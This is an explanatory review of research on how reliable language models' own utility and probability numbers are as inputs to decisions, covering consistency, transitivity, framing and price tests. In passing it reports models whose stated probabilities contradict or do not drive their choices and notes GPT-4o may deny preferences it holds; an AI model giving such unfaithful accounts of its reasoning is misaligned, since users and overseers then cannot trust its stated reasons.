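# How reliable are language models' own numerical utility estimates as inputs to decisions

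## What utility numbers are and how they enter a model's decision

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever passage it receives, which lets it answer questions. Many people now ask these models what to do, such as which of several flights to book or whether a patient needs a scan, and the model names an option. On request, it will also write down one number for how good each outcome would be and another for how likely it is. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the first number is called a *utility* and the second a *probability*. A *stated utility* or *stated probability* is one that the model writes itself.

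In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then a leading model, whether a California farmer with ten acres should plant apples or grapefruit to maximize profit. The prompt included a summary of a government report on the fruit market, along with current yields and prices. GPT-4 multiplied yield by price and got $4,636 an acre for apples and $11,116.71 for grapefruit, the latter about two dollars off the correct product. It recommended grapefruit, but apples turned out to be the better crop in the following year's data.

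Revenue per acre is effectively a utility, but it describes the current season, while the farmer's income depends on the next one. We also cannot tell from the reply alone whether the multiplication produced the recommendation. GPT-4 may have favoured grapefruit because the report mentioned rising grapefruit prices, and calculated the revenue afterwards. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar problem with direct answers in general, which they thought tended to echo the sentiment of the text in the prompt.

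### Expected utility

An option's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In decision theory, the recommended option is the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose one option is certain and has utility 60. The other is a gamble, which leads with probability 0.7 to an outcome worth 90 and otherwise to an outcome worth 10. The gamble's expected utility is

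0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 63 + 3 = 66,

which beats 60, so the gamble wins. Lower the probability to 0.6 and the sum becomes 54 + 4 = 58. Now the sure option wins. The two are level at a probability of 0.625, and a forecaster who wavers between 0.6 and 0.65 is wavering between two different decisions.

Errors in the utilities can also change the choice. With the probability back at 0.7, rating the sure option 67 instead of 60 would reverse it, and few people could defend the difference between a 60 and a 67 on a rating scale. Many decisions are not this close, though, and rougher numbers are enough for them. If the sure option were worth only 20, the gamble would be the better choice at any probability above 0.125.

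Costs work the same way with the sign reversed. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out of university. Supporting a student who would have stayed costs 100, and not supporting one who drops out costs 1,000. If *p* is the probability of dropout, support has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 100 and no support has an expected cost of *p* × 1,000. The two are equal when *p* = 100/1,100, or about 0.091. A one-in-ten chance of dropout is therefore enough to justify support, even though the student will most likely stay.

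A choice can depend on whether a probability is 0.6 or 0.7, so it matters how reliable a model's stated probabilities are. They are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which the model gives a 70% probability happen. Calibration can be checked only over many forecasts, and calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful for a decision. A model that gave every student the average dropout rate would be calibrated but would not help in deciding whom to support.

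### Scales, order and distance

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the modern theory in the 1940s, defined utility through gambles. Two reference outcomes can get any two numbers, as long as the better outcome gets the higher one. Here the numbers are 10 and 90. A utility of 60 for the sure option then means that the agent is indifferent between that option and a gamble with a 0.625 chance of the better outcome and a 0.375 chance of the worse one. Utility has no natural zero or unit because the two reference numbers are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale gives to the freezing and boiling points of water.

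Rescaling every utility in the same way doesn't change how the options rank. If we double all the utilities above and add 5, the sure option is worth 125 and the gamble is worth 0.7 × 185 + 0.3 × 25 = 137, which is 2 × 66 + 5, so the gamble still ranks higher. In general, if every utility *U* becomes *aU* + *b*, with *a* positive, every expected utility changes in the same way, because the probabilities add up to 1.

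Comparing utilities from different scales can change a decision. Suppose a program has a model rate the sure option in one prompt and the gamble's two outcomes in another. Both prompts ask for a rating from 0 to 100, but the second also lists some excellent alternatives. Compared with these, the model rates the gamble's outcomes ten points lower, at 80 and 0, even though the outcomes are the same as before. The gamble's expected utility is now 56, so the program picks the sure option. Lowering all three ratings by ten points would not have changed the choice.

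Published utilities can mislead in the same way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) computed models' utilities separately for each subject area and shifted them so that each area's average was zero. Saving some number of animals and saving some number of people from a particular country can therefore both have a utility of zero because each is average for its own area, which is no reason to think the two outcomes are equally good.

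Expressing utility in money partly solves the problem of choosing a unit and a zero, since a dollar is a unit and buying nothing is a sensible zero. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) use this scale when they have models estimate the highest price a person would pay for a flight or a hotel room, although they found that these dollar judgments disagree when models are asked in different ways. The dollar scale also assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, which leaves out tight budgets and the fact that a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

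Choosing between two certain outcomes requires knowing only which is better, which is *ordinal* information. Choices that involve gambles require *cardinal* information, which is how far apart the outcomes are. If the middle of the three outcomes worth 90, 60 and 10 rises to 80, their order stays the same, but the gamble, still worth 66, is now worse than the sure option. So a model could rank every outcome exactly as its user would and still recommend the wrong gamble.

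Even numbers that only rank options require preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no numbers can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. If preferences are transitive and cover every pair, suitable numbers exist. But *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that any other numbers in the same order would represent them equally well. Measuring how strongly someone prefers one option to another takes more evidence or more assumptions.

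### Stated, fitted and inferred utility

Researchers can also obtain utilities that the model never writes down. Mazeika and colleagues worked with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders to allow for the effect of position. Then they searched for the numbers that best reproduced all the choices. A number obtained this way is a *fitted utility*.

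The fitting needs a theory of why the same model sometimes picks A and sometimes B. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

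where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of one unit between the means implies that the model picks the better outcome about 84% of the time, and a gap of two units about 98%. Distance on this scale thus comes from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another. Whether it is also the distance that one should multiply by probabilities is a further matter, and Mazeika and colleagues test it separately.

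*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct way to obtain utilities that a model hasn't stated. Before a model writes a word, it computes a raw score for each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. When the answer must be a single label from a menu, this conversion has exactly the same form as a choice model that economists have used since the 1970s, with the scores as utilities. Here too the zero is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

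An *inferred utility* comes from running the dropout calculation backwards, from decisions to utilities. Suppose a model reports a dropout probability for each of many students and recommends support whenever that probability exceeds 0.25. The best explanation is that the model treats a missed dropout as three times as bad as unnecessary support, because that ratio gives a threshold of 0.25. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) applies a version of this reasoning that allows for noise, and compares the result with the utilities the model claims to be using. Choices alone can't show how bad each error is in absolute terms. The method also assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it reports, so the inferred ratio is wrong if the model acts on different ones.

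Any of these numbers can describe either the model's own preferences or its estimate of a user's, and the two are easy to confuse. Mazeika and colleagues addressed the model as "you" to elicit its own preferences, whereas a travel assistant has to estimate what its user wants. That estimate can be wrong, and the user can tell by looking at the recommended flight. No such outside check exists for a model's own preferences, so researchers can do little more than test whether they are consistent and whether they predict what the model does. Ford and colleagues add that consistency does not guarantee a good estimate of a user's preferences either, because a model could give perfectly consistent valuations that the user would reject.

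### Programs that act on the numbers

Liu and colleagues built the DeLLMa system in 2024 to improve on the grapefruit answer by making a model follow decision theory one step at a time.

The model first lists the unknowns that could affect the user's goal. For the farmer, these include the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and next year's change in the price and yield of each fruit. The model then lists a few possible values for each unknown, such as continued drought or mild improvement.

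The model then forecasts by attaching one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", to each possible value of each unknown. A program looks up a number for each phrase and adjusts the numbers so that they sum to 1. One version of the farming problem has 16 unknowns with three values each, which makes about 43 million possible futures, so the program draws a sample of them. It treats the unknowns as independent, which is a simplification because drought and yield are clearly related.

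In the third step, the program computes utilities from the model's rankings instead of asking the model to state them. It pairs each sampled future with each possible crop and shows the model a batch of these pairs to rank from best to worst for the farmer. It then splits the rankings into pairwise comparisons and uses them to fit a utility for every crop-future pair. Finally, without involving the model, the program averages each crop's utilities over the sampled futures and returns the crop with the highest average.

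DeLLMa's best version, running on GPT-4, picked the best crop in 73.3% of 120 farming problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model given only the plain question, did so in 33.3%. On 120 stock-picking problems, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%. These results are weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere, because they come from 2024 models and the farming problems cover only one year and seven fruits. Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-4's preferences between pairs with their own and found 70.4% agreement, slightly below the 77.5% between two human annotators.

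Later systems pass the numbers to a program in other ways. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LISTEN, in which a user states in ordinary language what they want, for instance a direct flight from Chicago to New York that leaves after work on Friday. In the LISTEN-U version, the model turns this description into a weight for each attribute, such as price, duration and number of stops. A program rescales every attribute to between 0 and 1, computes a weighted sum for each of 903 flights, and picks the flight with the highest sum. The model then reads that flight's full details and may revise the weights, and the cycle repeats.

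The rescaling brings back the problem with units, because a weight on price now represents how much the gap between the cheapest and most expensive flights on the list matters, and the model writes its first weights before it has seen any flights. A weighted sum also cannot express a hard limit, such as a $400 budget. When Jovine and colleagues removed the strict requirements from a request for headphones, LISTEN-U did markedly better. Their alternative, LISTEN-T, uses no weights and has the model pick winners from small batches, as in a tournament.

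*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for problems where each trial is expensive, such as tuning a car's design. After each round of trials, the user comments in words. A language model reads the comments and judges, for many pairs of results, which the user would prefer. A statistical model then fits a utility to those judgments and uses it to choose the next trials.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model stated a numerical probability that the user would be satisfied with each result. The pairwise judgments worked better. This is some evidence that fitted utilities work better than stated ones, but Ford and colleagues note that the variant also changed the response scale, the statistical model and the trials selected. A probability of satisfaction is an odd utility, because a result sure to satisfy and a result sure to delight would both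 score close to 1. The "users" in these experiments were language models given a description of the preferences they were to express.

### Whether the numbers cause the choice

In DeLLMa, LISTEN-U and LILO, a program computes the choice from the utility numbers, so the numbers affect the choice by design. When the options are flights, for example, a large enough change to a weight makes the program return a different flight, which anyone can check by editing the weight and rerunning the program.

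A model's estimates can affect its decisions only slightly. In a test on the farming problems, Liu and colleagues kept each model's list of possible futures but replaced its forecast likelihoods with equal ones. Accuracy fell only slightly for two of the three models, from 60.0% to 58.3% for GPT-4 and from 47.5% to 45.8% for Google's Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's Claude 3 lost more, falling from 40.8% to 32.5%.

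When a model both writes the numbers and makes the choice, it is less clear whether the numbers determine the choice. Liu and colleagues ran a comparison in which the model listed the unknowns, estimated their likelihood and then announced a decision, with no program in between. Because a language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, the written likelihoods can affect the decision. But the original question and the market report are also in the prompt, and the model may base its decision directly on them instead.

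The numbers a model writes can be only loosely connected to its choice. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses an agent prompt that instructs a model to give every available action a probability of being the best next step, and then to select the action with the highest probability. But the answer template puts the choice before the probabilities, so a model that fills it in from top to bottom writes its choice before the numbers that are supposed to determine it. At most, both come from the same computation inside the model. The researchers also used a second arrangement, in which a program reads the model's internal probabilities for the option labels and picks the highest, so those probabilities do determine the choice.

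A model's choice sometimes contradicts the number it gives. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six small models on decisions like the dropout case. Without special training or written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Even when the two agree, the number may not have determined the choice. A model that favours grapefruit for some other reason may write a high figure for grapefruit to match, and the reply would look the same as one in which the choice was based on the figure. Telling these cases apart takes an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of the process to see whether the result changes. One intervention researchers have used is altering the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

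We can ask whether such a number is a good estimate and whether it affects the decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for probabilities in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A decision maker can sincerely hold a mistaken belief and act on it. A model can also state a probability, possibly an accurate one, that has little to do with what determines its decision. Which question matters more depends on how the number is used. Someone who feeds a model's ratings into a program like LISTEN-U already knows that the ratings will affect the result, and needs them to be consistent, stable when the wording changes, and calibrated where they are probabilities. A doctor who reads the numbers as the model's reasons for recommending a scan needs to know whether different numbers would have changed the recommendation.

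## Whether repeated choices fit one ranking

Anyone who relies on a model's utilities needs the model to be consistent. A basic test is to have it make many choices and check whether one ranking reproduces them. This test bears most directly on fitted utilities, because software can find best-fitting numbers for any set of choices, even coin flips. The numbers are meaningful only if the fit is good.

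### How the fitting works

Mazeika and colleagues repeated each A-or-B prompt ten times. The Thurstonian model estimates utilities from the proportion of answers that favour each outcome, so more lopsided answers produce a wider gap in utility.

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a pet parrot 84% of the time. If the variances in each pair add up to 1, each proportion implies a utility gap of one unit. The horse should then be two units above the parrot, and the model should pick it over the parrot 98% of the time. If the model does so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities can reproduce all three proportions. With the variances held fixed, the utilities that make the observed choices most likely put the horse about 0.39 above the kayak and the kayak about 0.39 above the parrot. These predict 65% for each of the first two pairs and 78% for the horse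 against the parrot. The fitting program still returns a utility for each outcome, so the inconsistency shows up only as a mismatch between the predicted and observed proportions.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues first asked about a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the model's choices. They then asked about pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, fitted again, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they tested whether the utilities predicted the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

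### The 2025 results

Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure on 23 models from 2024 and earlier, and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as scores rose, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. Larger models' utilities also predicted left-out choices better, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* later reported a mean accuracy of 94.4% for seven newer models. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the outcome the model usually picked had the higher utility, so their accuracy measure tests the order of the outcomes but very little about the distances between them.

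Their expected-utility tests do depend on the distances between utilities. They added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility to each. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.2. The average gap between the fitted and expected utilities was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true of events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each one is.

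This is the study's best evidence that the distances between utilities are meaningful, but it is weaker than it seems. Any sensible chooser ranks a coin flip for $100 between $100 and nothing, and that alone puts the flip's utility less than half the gap away from the midpoint, where it should be. Even if the error shrinks with scale, it may still be too large for a close decision.

In another test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions instead of A-or-B ones. For example, they asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and compared the answer with the fitted utilities of the candidates. The largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the ranking carries over to some extent from one kind of question to another, though these models still often named a different option. Because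 the questions were hypothetical, the test doesn't show what a model would do in a real task.

Superficial changes to the questions also produced utilities that correlated strongly with the original ones. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and placing the questions inside software-engineering logs. The correlation would stay high even if a new wording multiplied every gap between utilities by the same factor, so this too is mainly evidence about their order.

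### What a low cycle rate rules out

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles. A rate below 1% is therefore far below chance.

Transitive choices show that a model is following some ordering, but that ordering need not be by value. A model that always picked the outcome with the longer description, for example, would never produce a cycle. Transitivity also doesn't show how much more a model values one outcome than another, and choices between gambles depend on those differences.

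The results also depend on which outcomes are compared. The list in the 2025 study includes an asteroid causing global devastation and a gift of ten terabytes of cloud storage, and choices between outcomes that far apart are unlikely to form a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on closer comparisons. The models read pairs of short stories in which someone violates a different moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and chose the worse violation. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The stories came from an existing collection with severity ratings, which the study used to build six versions of all 21 pairs, each at a different level of severity. Each model saw each version in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in total.

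In 60% of these sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice on every pair. The model chose the higher-ranked option at least nine times out of ten on every pair in only 13% of the sets.

Random choices would fit one ranking in about 0.24% of such sets, so the models' choices were far more consistent than chance. The result also conflicts less with the 2025 figure than it seems to. Seven principles form 35 triples, and a single cycle is enough to keep a set from fitting one ranking, so a cycle rate of 1.1% could in principle produce failures in 40% of sets. For someone who needs to rank seven options, the 40% failure rate matters more than the rate of cycles per triple.

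### Value ladders

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) based an experiment on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list.

The researchers first dropped topics with no clear better or worse direction, such as jobs and books. For each remaining outcome, they identified one property that made it more or less desirable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The steps had to differ in quality or severity, not number. For example, a ladder could run from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five.

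Human reviewers checked the ladders and sent 35 back for revision. The researchers then kept a ladder only if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly picked the better of two steps at least 95% of the time and put all seven steps in the intended order. GPT-5.5 also argued for and against each step being a real improvement, and the researchers discarded ladders with strong evidence against them. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

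In the main experiment, the model chose between each step of every ladder and each of 30 fixed statements about other outcomes. It made each comparison 20 times, with half the trials in each order. This gives a run of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, one per step. If the model's preferences are coherent, the win rate should never fall as the ladder rises. A run that climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.90 passes, but one that drops from 0.50 at the fourth step to 0.48 at the fifth fails, because the model chose a better version less often than a worse one. Each model produced 3,000 runs.

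Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of runs passed. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They often failed to apply that judgment when comparing the steps with something else.

The pass rate overstates how erratic the models are. A run contains six upward steps, and if each had an independent 92% chance of avoiding a fall in the win rate, only 61% of runs would pass. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 also counts as a failure, although the model still prefers both versions to the rival statement. A true cycle requires the win rate to fall from above one half to below it. A model with a single ranking can produce a drop that stays above one half if its valuation of the better version varies more between occasions than its valuation of the worse one.

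Ajayi and colleagues also used less strict measures. On average, the best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. For about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices left out of the analysis. The models clearly respond to improvements in the right direction, but they don't reliably order steps that are close together.

The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers calculated its win rates from its word probabilities. Win rates calculated this way are rarely exactly tied, and even the slightest dip counts as a failure. This probably explains part of the low score, since the model's runs fitted a rising curve better than average. Without this model, the mean pass rate is 62.8%.

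Six models ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model by at least 17 points. The smallest of these models scored higher with reasoning than the largest did without it, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. The evidence for this comes largely from one company's models, since the gains outside that family are small and GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored lower with reasoning.

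Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they did not test this.

They also found lower scores on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. The evidence is thin, because only one ladder concerns religion, three concern personal freedom and four concern life and species.

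The effect of capability is in dispute. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, replicated the 2025 pattern under more realistic conditions. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to carry out the one it chose. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67).

Part of this trend comes from weak models that tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position. With the most biased models excluded, the correlation for the Quora questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance. The correlation for a set of professional tasks weakened to −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. Their findings are compatible with those of Ajayi and colleagues, since cycles could become rarer as models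 become more capable while smaller reversals on the ladders persist.

### Tests on the scores behind the answer

Some experiments examine the raw scores that a model computes for each possible answer before it writes anything. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and a measure of its risk. The study read the scores directly from seven models that allow it and relied mostly on repeated answers for the other five. None of the models reasoned before answering.

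The models' choices largely met several conditions for a utility function. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Preferences also shifted smoothly as a portfolio gradually improved. Choices were mostly transitive: when a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95% for every other model, where random answers would give 50%. These figures average over both orders of the options. They are probably close to a best case, because options described by two numbers are easier to compare consistently than options as different as a horse and a tax policy.

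The models did badly on two conditions. The first is that a model should treat identical options alike. When options A and B are the same portfolio, it should assign each label a probability of one half, which scores 1 on the researchers' index. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to choosing one label at least 95% of the time.

The other condition is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If a model is twice as likely to choose portfolio A as portfolio B, adding a third portfolio that is worse than both should not change that ratio. The index is again 1 when the ratio stays the same, and 0.5 when it changes by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4. GPT-4o scored 0.30, equivalent to a more than fivefold change in the ratio.

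Such a change seldom alters the decision. If a model favours A by a thousand to one, a fivefold shift in those odds still leaves A far ahead, and only nearly equal options are likely to swap places. The researchers therefore describe the order of a model's preferences as fairly stable and their intensity as unstable. This instability is a problem for anyone who wants to multiply the utilities by probabilities. The distances between fitted utilities are based on how often the model picks one option over another, and these frequencies can depend on which other options are available.

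### One ranking or several

A Thurstonian fit treats cycles as noise around a single ranking. But a committee can vote in cycles even if each member has a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a language model's choices look more like a committee's than like a single ranking with noise.

One study had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the choices were more inconsistent than one noisy ranking would produce. This remained true among answers to the same wording in the same order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman,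 and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test assumes equal noise for every outcome, whereas the Thurstonian model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Differences in noise could explain some of the excess, but not a full cycle like GPT-OSS's.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted several rankings at once, together with the probability that the model uses each. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking had nearly all the probability. At the other extreme, fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the car dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly five rankings.

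The researchers suggest that models absorb incompatible values from millions of authors. Yet DeepSeek-R1's answers about half-lives, which are matters of fact, also required about four rankings, so incomplete knowledge can produce the same pattern. In the moral comparisons of Wasson and colleagues, a mixture of rankings could account for the exact choice probabilities in only 22% of sets.

### Forced choice and the order of options

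Most of these experiments require the model to pick one of two options. Critics object that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. The models chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examines a much-quoted result about GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from the model's forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The later experiment had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in different countries on a rating scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it consistently rated all the lives as equal when the scale had a neutral fifth point.

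Mazeika and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that a model with no preference chooses the same letter whichever way round the options appear. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, which the Thurstonian model represents as equal utility, so by this argument forced choice does no harm.

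They add that averaging over orders made the utilities much better at predicting left-out choices. This is weak support, since averaging removes any effect of position, whatever its cause. The portfolio experiment is better support, because most models picked almost entirely by position when the two portfolios were identical and there was no reason to prefer either.

The reply works for ties, but it does not explain the result about countries. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between lives in different countries and had shown it by always picking the same letter, the fitted utilities would have been equal. GPT-4o may have a real preference that it does not express when a neutral answer is available, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked outright. Or the preference may be trivial, and the method may have magnified it. A person offered $101 or $100 takes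 the larger sum every time, though the extra dollar hardly matters. A Thurstonian fit would put the two sums far apart because the choice is perfectly consistent. The answer "depends" is also a problem, because a model that needs more information has not judged the two outcomes equally good.

Averaging can also produce a ranking that a model never follows. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the options in their moral comparisons, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least serious in the choices of xAI's Grok. Mazeika and colleagues would attribute such reversals to near-indifference and average them out.

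Averaging over all orders and levels of severity gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, this averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. The fifth model, Llama 4, had cycles in 11 of 35 triples even after averaging, more than the roughly nine expected from random choices. A user who asks once, with the options in one order, may therefore get an answer that the averaged ranking does not predict.

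## Whether the number survives a change of question

A model can rank options consistently and still give numbers that depend on the form of the question. Ford and colleagues tested for this with two questions about money. One describes an item, such as a flight, and asks for the highest price a particular user would pay for it. The other describes two offers, each an item with a listed price, and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the offers. The answer is positive if the second price would have to rise and negative if it would have to fall.

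### What the two answers should have in common

Let *U*(*x*) be what item *x* is worth to the user in dollars, compared with buying nothing. Buying it at price *p* gives a net value of *U*(*x*) − *p*. This is zero at the highest price the user would pay, so the answer to the first question should be *U*(*x*).

Now let offer A be item *x* at price *p*, and offer B be item *y* at price *q*. Adding an amount *r* to B's price makes the user indifferent when

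*U*(*y*) − (*q* + *r*) = *U*(*x*) − *p*,

which rearranges to

*r* = [*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*].

The answer to the second question should therefore equal the difference between the two net values. Subtracting one answer to the first question from the other also estimates that difference, and the two estimates should agree on average.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $380, and at most $520 for flight B, which costs $450. The net values are $20 and $70, so B's price could rise by $50 before the traveller stopped preferring it. But the model outputs $15 when asked for this increase directly. The discrepancy is $35, about 8% of the average listed price of $415. Both methods favour flight B, but if the direct answer had been −$15, a program using it would have booked flight A.

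Ford and colleagues added a check that needs only the second question: the answers for two steps should add up to the answer for the whole comparison. For example, if offer M's price could rise by $20 before A became the better choice, and B's price could rise by $10 before M became the better choice, then B's price should be able to rise by $30 before A became the better choice.

The derivation assumes that we can simply subtract price from value, and it also depends on how the model interprets the first question. That question doesn't say that the alternative is buying nothing, so a model might answer with something closer to a normal market price. But if the model misjudges the alternative by the same amount for both items, the error cancels out in the subtraction, and the check through an intermediate offer doesn't use maximum prices.

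### The results for flights, apartments and hotels

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions. Each question came with a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, with three users for each type of item. The models answered every question 15 times in separate conversations, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. The researchers then chose one dollar value per item to match each model's average answers as closely as possible. They let each item take any value, so a poor fit could not come from a wrong assumption about, for example, how much an extra hour of travel matters.

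No model passed. The researchers ran a separate test for each of the nine users. Five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The first three columns of the table give the typical error remaining after the best fit, as a percentage of the listed prices. A program could use either question to choose between two offers, and the last column counts the comparisons, out of 48, in which the two questions clearly favoured opposite offers.

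| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite offers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 (12.5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 (2.1%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 (4.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 (10.4%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 (2.1%) |

Claude Opus 4.8 failed all three apartment tests and Qwen failed none, although Qwen's remaining error for apartments was larger, averaging $65 against Claude's $38. Qwen's answers varied so much from call to call that chance could have produced its larger error, so its total of four failures doesn't show that it is the most consistent model.

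The hotel errors are several times larger than the others, partly because the researchers had fewer values to adjust. With only three kinds of hotel room, they fitted three values to 23 average answers. For flights they fitted 19 values to 38 answers, so the fit could absorb more of the error. If the discrepancies were random, this would make the hotel errors about a third larger than the flight errors, far less than the actual difference. The prices probably matter more. Rooms rated at half a star, 2.8 stars and five stars each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, so some questions asked what price change would make a half-star room at $1,000 acceptable.

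Large dollar errors caused few reversals, however. Across all six models, hotels accounted for only one of the 19 reversals and flights for 12. This is probably because the hotel offers were far apart in value, so an error of $100 left the better offer ahead, whereas an error of $15 could change which of two similar flights ranked higher. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its preference between flights in five of 18 comparisons.

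These counts are conservative because a reversal counted only if it exceeded random variation under both questions. Disagreement about the size of the difference was much more common. Depending on the model, the direct answer and the difference in maximum prices disagreed by more than chance in 41.7% to 87.5% of the 48 comparisons. The check through intermediate offers failed in 6.2% to 68.8% of 96 comparisons, but these failures were generally smaller and seldom reversed the preferred offer. The models' answers were therefore least consistent when the type of question changed.

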